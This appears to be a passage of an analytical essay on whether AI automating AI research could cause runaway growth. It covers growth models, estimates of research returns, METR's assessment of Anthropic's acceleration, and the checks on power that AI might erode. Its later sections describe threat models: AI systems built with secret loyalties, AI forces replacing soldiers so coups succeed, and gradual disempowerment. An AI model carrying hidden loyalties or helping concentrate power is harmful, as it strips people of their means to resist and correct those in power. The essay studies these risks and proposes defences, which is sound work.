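Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. Starting from 2019, the chance of the economy never reaching infinity came out at about 1 in 10^69, though Roodman had hoped that the random shocks would make an infinite economy possible but not certain. The median date for reaching infinity was 2047, give or take 16 years.

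Roodman takes the result as a sign that something big could happen, most plausibly through AI, and that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. The date depends on choices about the data. Using only population data moves it to 2175. Adding estimates that go back to a million years BC, and using yearly figures after 1950, moves it to 2060.

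The instability in Roodman's models can lead to collapse as well as explosive growth. In one simulation, two economies start with amounts of technology and capital that differ by about 0.3%. One decays for good, while the other stagnates for a long time and then explodes. In another, growth uses up natural resources, and a boom that looks unstoppable turns into a crash that takes output almost to zero. When Roodman fitted his equation to the full million years, it implied a 98% chance that our ancestors would never take off at all. He thought this might mean that humanity was lucky, or that the model is incomplete, "which surely it is".

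The equation fits the twelve thousand years as a whole well, but not the last two hundred. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the equation predicted from earlier data, and Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. In recent decades output has been lower than predicted. On the straight line he draws towards 2047, the economy should have grown to two and a half times its size between 2000 and 2019, with growth above 6% a year by the end. It only doubled, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no later surge in the United States, where growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic.

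Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but those slowdowns were shorter relative to how long doubling took at the time. World population did not grow between 1200 and 1400, a period about a fifth as long as its doubling time then. The present slowdown began around 1960, and the world economy has doubled roughly three times since. It is therefore harder to reconcile with a curve on which each doubling should come sooner than the last.

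### How good are the ancient numbers?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the data behind such curves. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Some of the numbers are also partly circular, since scholars who lack a census often estimate population from their view of how the economy behaved. For example, Roodman filled gaps in his series by assuming that income rises and falls with population, so the series shows people getting slightly poorer during the century of the Black Death, when Europeans probably got richer.

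Garfinkel fitted a growth equation to the population data up to 1700 and got an exponent somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5, where zero would mean ordinary exponential growth. He concluded that a single change of pace around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a growth rate that had been rising for millennia. He also thought Kremer gives too much credit to invention, because much premodern growth came from clearing land and spreading existing crops.

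The range from −0.2 to 0.5 is still consistent with hyperbolic growth. It rules out Kremer's exponent of 1, but an exponent of 0.4 would also lead to a blow-up. Garfinkel mainly showed that nobody can tell from these numbers whether growth was hyperbolic.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, accepted much of this in an exchange below Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show that growth sped up in that period. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. The usual estimates have it multiplying by about 40, so growth must have sped up. But if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100. Given how bad the data are, that is close enough to 40 that growth may not have sped up at all.

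Christiano denied that this favours the staircase. A model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thought that growth since 1500, where the data are best, looks more like continuous acceleration. Garfinkel answered that the figures for 1500 to 1800 are unreliable too, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a one-off boost. He also thought that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew so differently that one equation was unlikely to cover them all. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later reply on the blog Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

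Garfinkel is right about the data, and his criticism is worth reading before taking 2047 seriously as a date. It does less to weaken the broader claim that growth has sped up, since nobody in the exchange doubts that the economy grows far faster now than it did under farming. Even if growth has risen in steps, from one mode to another, the present pace may not last. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that someone who believes in growth modes should expect slower growth for now than someone who believes in the smooth curve, but may also expect a sudden change to a much faster mode.

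### Restraint and acceleration on different timescales

Recent work on productivity also finds steady stretches separated by jumps. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that across countries and periods it grows linearly, by a constant amount each year, so the percentage slowly falls. But an earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that this yearly amount had stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. An economist in 1900 could have measured decades of steady, linear growth without knowing that the 1930 increase was coming.

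Someone living in 3000 BC would have had even less reason to expect change. At the average pace Kremer gives for the ten millennia before AD 1, the population would have grown by less than 2% in a fifty-year life, and one bad harvest could have reversed that growth. Good and bad years would have seemed to cancel out, as they do in a system under negative feedback. Yet the population grew about fortyfold over those ten thousand years.

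Some of the restraints also take time to act. The Malthusian limit works through births and deaths, so it takes a generation or more. It could keep people poor while technology took many centuries to double, but it failed once technology improved by more than a fraction of a per cent a year. The demographic transition has also taken decades to slow population growth. A much faster process could outrun both. But the difficulty of finding new ideas rises with the number of ideas people have already found, not with the number of years that have passed. If discovery went a hundred times faster, the easy discoveries would run out a hundred times sooner.

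## Would AI that does AI research keep speeding up?

AI systems that do AI research will use up the easy discoveries faster, but their discoveries can also add to their numbers, which gives them an advantage over human researchers. When they find a way to run AI on half the computing power, their company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the discoveries get harder.

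### The threshold at r = 1

AI systems improve AI software, which includes the algorithms, training methods and data. Better software gets more research effort from the same computers, and that effort improves the software again. To see what this loop can do by itself, suppose that AI does all the research and computing power is fixed.

The returns to research, r, measure how quickly research gets harder. The value of r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort to date, doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must double twice to double efficiency once.

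To double efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But after each doubling the same computers supply twice as much effort per year. The time a doubling takes is therefore the time the last one took, multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

This is less than 1 when r is above 1, so the doublings come faster and faster. When r is exactly 1 they come at a steady pace, and when r is below 1 they slow down. In the simple growth equation, e is equal to 1 − 1/r. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

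| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% as long as the last | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 6.3 years | after 9.2 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | never |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years | never |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years | never |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of this table, including the two where growth blows up. When r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more effort than the last, but twice as much effort is available.

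It would be hard to tell in the early years which row of the table the world was in, because the first eightfold improvement takes 2.7 years if r is 1.2 and 3.6 years if r is 0.8. The value of r could also change. It must eventually fall, because software can't become infinitely efficient, so a blow-up in the table means only that the loop would keep accelerating until something changed.

### Yudkowsky's reactor and Hanson's objection

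In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about returns on reinvestment. He asked how much more intelligent an AI would become by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to is called k. The reaction died away if k was below 1 and grew if k was above 1.

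In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946 on their own. If they alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this beforehand and pulled the control rod out a little at a time. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same with AI.

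He said that he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the difference between prompt and delayed neutrons is useful for thinking about AI. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, but a better chip design has to wait for a factory. The fixed-computing calculation tests whether prompt improvements, such as better algorithms, would be enough to run the loop.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

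- **Fizzle.** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those adds less than 0.01. This is much harsher than an r slightly below 1, with which software would improve forever at a slowing pace.
- **Combustion.** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. No single system matters much beside billions of people who are also inventing things.
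- **Explosion.** An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and improves so much that by the time the easy gains run out it can build new kinds of hardware.

He attributed something like the combustion view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson's own objection was that whoever tries to improve a mind will use up the easy improvements first, so the remaining tasks get harder. He argued this in the 1998 exchange with Vinge and again in 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog.

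Yudkowsky had two replies. The first was that evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than to get from earlier hominids to *Homo erectus*. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence because natural selection and a team of engineers search for improvements in different ways. The second was that agriculture and science made humanity richer, but people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from past economic growth, though it doesn't show that progress would be fast once AI does the research.

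Hanson was right that the tasks get harder, but Yudkowsky could agree and still expect an explosion. Their disagreement comes down to whether r is above or below 1, and neither had an estimate of it in 2008.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for an estimate of r in the record of human research, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues for several kinds of software. For computer vision r was about 1.4, and for the chess program Stockfish about 0.8. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could well overcome the rising difficulty of research.

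Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden ran a simulation in which r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 58% chance of being above 1. They guessed how much full automation would initially speed up software progress (2 to 32 times) and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. In about 60% of the runs, software alone produced more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. In about 20%, it produced more than ten years of progress in that time. They acknowledged that these figures depend heavily on guesswork.

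The estimates of r may be too high, because some improvements work better with more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the technique and then buys a thousand times as much computing power, it will credit the algorithm with gains it would not have got with a fixed number of chips.

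Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much. The error could matter more over a longer gap. In another of his invented examples, with models a year apart, the usual method shows a gain of 3.3 times and the corrected method a gain of 2.5 times. Measured in doublings, which is how r is calculated, the gain falls by about a quarter, from 1.74 to 1.32. Reducing an r of 1.2 by a quarter gives 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. This is no evidence about the true value of r, since the numbers are invented and the gap is longer than the one Davidson thinks companies use. But it shows that a best guess so close to 1 can't support much confidence that r is above or below the threshold.

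An experiment on small models found much slower progress than people usually attribute to the leading companies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year. Part of the gap may come from the small scale of the experiment and part from methods that companies keep secret. The importance of data also complicates the loop, because more AI researchers could filter text better but could not increase the amount that people have already written.

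### Can thinking replace experiments?

An AI researcher still has to test its ideas, and tests use computing power. If a million AI researchers share the same chips, most of them may spend their time waiting for results.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using data from 2014 to 2024 on the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated how far the companies shifted between researchers and computing power when their relative price changed. This gives the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of researchers to computing power when the relative price changes by 1%.

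If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but below 1 the chips become a bottleneck. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that chips are not a serious bottleneck. For the second, they used the same data but assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models, so that the same computing power allows fewer experiments as the models grow. This estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without more chips. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

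A middle position is an elasticity of exactly 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation of this kind from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce makes progress only 46% faster. The loop then accelerates only if r is above about 1.8, rather than above 1. But Eth and Davidson point out that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If that requirement fell as fast as efficiency rose, the threshold would go back to 1.

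### More code and faster research

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work in AI research for people to measure its effect, but the largest numbers did not measure progress. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher does the whole job about 1.8 times as fast.

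Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that an eightfold increase in code meant each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI can write long programs so easily.

Asking people how much AI helps them is not much better. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical participant reported working three times as fast, but thought the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Even the lower figures may be unreliable, because in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

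The tools have improved since, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer ones appear to speed programmers up. When METR (2026) ran a new experiment, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so METR considered the results unreliable and likely to understate the benefit.

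### The doubling at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on its unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability into one score.

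METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

The evidence has serious gaps. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to trust METR on the point that matters most to the feedback argument.

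According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. So the loop in the table, in which AI does all the research, had not started.

Anthropic itself claimed slightly less. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97, just under 2, from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document.

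Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only the software speeds up, it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
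2. Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up must be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's employees estimate it at about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but calls the estimate very uncertain. The agreement adds little support, because the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment judged their own speed so badly.

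Tadepalli questions the second step. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grows in proportion to the researchers' speed, labour accounts for only 55% of the faster software progress under Greenblatt's equation. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can expand its experiments without using more computing power to train its final models. This also weakens the evidence for a loop that could run on a fixed number of chips, since part of the speed-up would depend on continuing to buy more chips.

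The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread. In a November 2026 post, the blogger observed that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, possibly for the same reason.

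This would explain why the estimate is lower when METR includes other companies' models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, but believes AI was the main cause by October 2026. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic moved to a faster but steady pace, as OpenAI had before it, whereas Cotra's view implies that the pace should soon rise again. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

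Unreleased models make it harder for outsiders to tell which is happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models might not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, in which the faster pace lasts. Only a second increase in pace, with little growth in computing power for experiments, would show that the loop was accelerating by itself.

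### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful argument that no explosion will happen in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI might come close to human intelligence, but he denies that self-improvement would then take it orders of magnitude further, and gives five reasons. Later evidence has weakened some of these reasons more than others.

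Thorstad holds that such rapid growth, sustained for so long, is implausible to begin with, so defenders of the singularity hypothesis need very strong evidence. He thought it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. A measured doubling in the pace of progress is the sort of evidence he said was missing, and it should make the hypothesis more believable. But the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating through several factors of ten, which is far more than one doubling.

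**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the research workforce would also compound over those rounds. His main example is the eighteenfold rise in research effort behind Moore's Law between 1971 and 2014. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. Dividing the first number by the second, as is usual, gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. No explosion followed because chips did not do the research, but the example shows that r can be high even when research productivity falls steeply.

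**Bottlenecks.** If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process and not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This is a good reason not to confuse AI's share of the work with the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much of the company's AI research AI does. Even if that share reached 90%, progress might be no more than a few times faster. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and the limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tenth. Yudkowsky remarked that intelligent agents look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not try to push the control rod back out. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's details on this too.

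**Physical limits.** Thorstad pointed out that transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips were overheating and that new factories cost billions of dollars. He expected self-improving AI to run into similar trouble. So far, better software has kept AI improving despite such limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes Kaplan's figure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Software must have limits too, though nobody knows where they are.

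**Small gains from large inputs.** Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that if intelligence had grown in proportion to transistors, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence by transistor counts, but whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Each 400-point gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

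Thorstad invited his opponents to find a better measure that does grow exponentially. In 2025, METR published one based on how long software tasks take a skilled person. The length of task that AI could complete in half of its attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Computing power was also growing exponentially, so this trend does not show that abilities grow in proportion to computing power. The measure is also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

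Thorstad's strongest criticism is of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the book, the speed at which AI improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for how hard AI is to improve. Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as AI becomes more capable, reasoning that computers had doubled in power every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort had grown eighteenfold.

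That refutes Bostrom's reading of history, but the conclusion requires much less than Bostrom assumed. Steady doubling from constant effort would mean an infinite r, while the loop accelerates as long as r stays above 1. Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether r is above or below 1. Davidson has asked them to publish how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's computing power, which would let outsiders estimate r without counting gains from extra chips.

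## Which checks on power and error would still work?

The second step of the argument is that the restraints of human-scale history would stop working. This could happen whether r is above or below 1. Even an AI system that never improved itself could give one government or company more power than anyone has had before, if the usual limits on power failed.

Advanced AI might weaken, for different reasons, five checks that have limited power and error. Rivals have combined against rising powers. Rulers have needed the cooperation of soldiers and workers, and they have eventually died. Inventions have spread to imitators, and mistakes have stayed local long enough for people to correct them.

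### Rivals combine against a rising power

When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the others, they have a reason to help each other. This creates negative feedback, because the more the leader wins, the more enemies it has. Between 1805 and 1809, Napoleon beat Austria twice, Russia twice and Prussia once. In 1813, after he had lost most of an army in Russia, all three fought him together, with British money and Swedish troops. They defeated him at Leipzig, and he abdicated the following spring.

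The other powers needed most of a decade and several failed alliances to do this. A coalition has to notice the danger, agree about it and arm itself. If AI took a country from slightly ahead to overwhelmingly ahead within a year, its rivals might still be negotiating. They might not even know about its lead, since better software is much harder to see than an army on the border.

Sandberg doubted that anyone could get so far ahead. In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's idea, he discussed "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Some people had expected nuclear weapons to be one. But the United States could not enforce worldwide control over their development, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. Sandberg concluded that a technology is dominant only if it meets several conditions:

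- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

He thought superintelligence was unlikely to qualify, because there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes.

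AI changes some of the conditions on the list more than others. Detecting secret projects all over the world would once have taken an impossible number of analysts, and AI could supply them. The last condition is harder to get around, because a country with nuclear missiles on submarines can do terrible damage to a much cleverer enemy unless the enemy can find or disable them all. This is probably the best reason to think rivals would keep some power.

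Rivalry can limit what each side can do to the other while making both more careless. In a reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two states that were both convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event".

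### Rulers need soldiers and workers

Nobody can police a country alone, so a ruler depends on people who might refuse orders. In March 1920, right-wing troops marched into Berlin, drove out the elected government and installed a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The regular army would not fight the rebels. But millions of workers went on strike, officials ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not give him money, so he gave up after four days.

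Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make such cooperation unnecessary. They worry about AI systems that replace soldiers and officials and are loyal to a leader instead of the law. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies later rely on, or a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, weapons design and hacking. If machines that obeyed Kapp had run Berlin's power stations, ministries and central bank in 1920, the strike would have achieved very little.

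*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose this influence without a coup. States need their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which gives governments a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. "Rentier states", which live on income from something like oil, depend less on their taxpayers. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, any state could come to resemble one. Citizens might still vote, but they would have little to bargain with if the government stopped listening. They also could not count on AI security forces to refuse an order to shoot, as human forces sometimes do.

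Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only positive feedback, in which harm leads to more harm and society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. He thinks history makes this implausible. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People are already resisting AI through hunger strikes, deliberate corruption of training data and union bargaining. Many of the workers whose jobs are at risk this time are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. Jedlička expects that the biggest disruptions could come from people's anticipation of very advanced AI, before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

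Jedlička is right that a forecast without negative feedback deserves suspicion, as the doomsday equation for population showed. But his examples of such feedback are not very encouraging. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the British government used soldiers to suppress it. Hollywood's writers did better when their 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed them. A strike loses its force once a machine can do the work. People whose income depends on AI would also have a reason to oppose limits on it, and Jedlička expects them to form a powerful bloc.

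This kind of resistance is therefore strongest early on, while employers and governments still need people. It could be enough if people used that time to obtain protections that did not depend on their labour. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest guarding against coups by training AI systems to refuse to help with them, checking the systems for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most capable ones. An AI system that refused an illegal order would serve the same purpose as a soldier who refused one. But soldiers decide individually, whereas whoever controls the training of an AI system might change the behaviour of every copy at once.

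### Rulers die

Death ends the rule of leaders whom nobody can remove. Mao Zedong led China for 27 years, through a famine that killed tens of millions of people and then through the violence of the Cultural Revolution. Within a month of his death in September 1976, his successors arrested the Gang of Four, who had helped lead the Cultural Revolution. About two years later, Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, began to open the economy to markets.

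An AI system does not age, and its owner can store as many copies as they like. A dictator could use one to interpret and enforce their wishes long after their death, without relying on heirs who may want something different. Human institutions rarely follow a founder's wishes for that long, because new staff replace the old. Puritans founded Harvard in 1636 partly to train ministers, and its purpose has changed greatly since, without anyone having to overthrow the institution. A government run by AI might not drift in this way. In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would of course not change its most fundamental values.

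The best reply is that methods for giving an AI system the right values in the first place are imperfect, which should worry a dictator as much as anyone else. If the system misunderstood what the dictator wanted, it would enforce its mistaken interpretation. Companies also replace their AI models far more often than countries replace their rulers, and each replacement could change the values. But a regime that was satisfied with its system could stop replacing it.

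Death is too slow a check to rely on during a transition that took five years. If AI weakened it, the main effect would be that a bad outcome would last longer after the transition.

### Inventions spread to imitators

A technological lead is hard to keep, because other people buy, copy or steal the technology. The American government discovered this in the 1990s when it tried to restrict encryption software. It imposed export controls, proposed that all such software have a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and policy changes eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay by the Princeton computer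 scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recounts this history.

In 1998, Sandberg treated the question as a race between growth and diffusion, the spread of a technology from people who have it to people who don't. If each advance helps its owners make the next one, and they advance faster than knowledge spreads, the differences between groups will grow. The rich will also be able to hire the scientists and engineers who make growth even faster.

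Several things work in the other direction. Scientists publish their results, so latecomers can start from everything already known. Trade also helps, because sellers of information still have it after the sale, and even a very advanced group gains from having richer and more capable customers. New products also seemed to be spreading faster. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a *yuppie-nalle*, a yuppie's teddy bear, because almost nobody else owned one. By 1998 owning one was no longer a sign of status. Sandberg did not think either growth or diffusion always wins.

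A little arithmetic shows what the result depends on. Suppose AI ability doubles every D months and the imitators are always L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

METR estimated that the length of software task AI can complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead of its imitators can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as theirs. If AI made research progress ten times as fast but imitation still took four months, the leader could handle tasks more than 50 times as long as theirs. If imitation also became ten times as fast, the factor would stay at 1.5. So a short delay is only reassuring if it gets shorter as progress speeds up.

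In 2026, the delay between the best AI and what the public could use was short, "at most a few months" according to Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight Institute essay. This was partly because the leading companies sell access to their models and some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The essay gives no measurement to support the figure, and companies also have unreleased models. Still, a few months is much shorter than the four years of the American nuclear monopoly.

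Having a copy of a model also doesn't give someone the leader's power, because a company with a million chips can run far more copies than a university that has downloaded an equally good model. Open-weight models exist only because their developers choose to publish them. If developers stopped doing so, and the leading companies kept their best systems for their own use, imitators would have to rely on theft or their own research.

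Sandberg had a second reason to think that no small group could pull far ahead. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs experts in more fields, and a group that hired them all would no longer be small. Sandberg guessed that developing technology indefinitely without outsiders would take somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

This was a good argument in 1998, but it assumes that experts are people. If AI systems could do the work of every kind of specialist, the smallest self-sufficient group might be a few people with a data centre and the factories and power stations to maintain it. Vinge anticipated this, replying that one symptom of an approaching singularity would be that the most effective research organisations were no longer short of scientists and engineers. A second would be lasting unemployment caused by technology,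 as opposed to jobs moving between industries.

The change has started by Vinge's first test, but it has some way to go because AI companies still need people for the most important parts of training a model. Making chips still takes companies and specialists in many countries. Until machines can do that work, a group that broke away from everyone else would soon have trouble replacing its computers.

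### Mistakes stay local until people can correct them

Most new things have flaws, and it helps if they don't reach everyone at once. In 1957 a West German company began to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women also took for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the government, kept asking the American manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe. Because of this delay, doctors abroad discovered the harm before the drug reached most American families, and the manufacturer withdrew its application.

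An AI company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model on the same day. If the model has a subtle flaw, it affects them all, and there may be no unaffected country to compare with. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about culture. Societies often discover that an idea is harmful by watching what happens to the people who adopt it. If AI produces and spreads ideas much faster, there will be less time to notice the damage and correct it.

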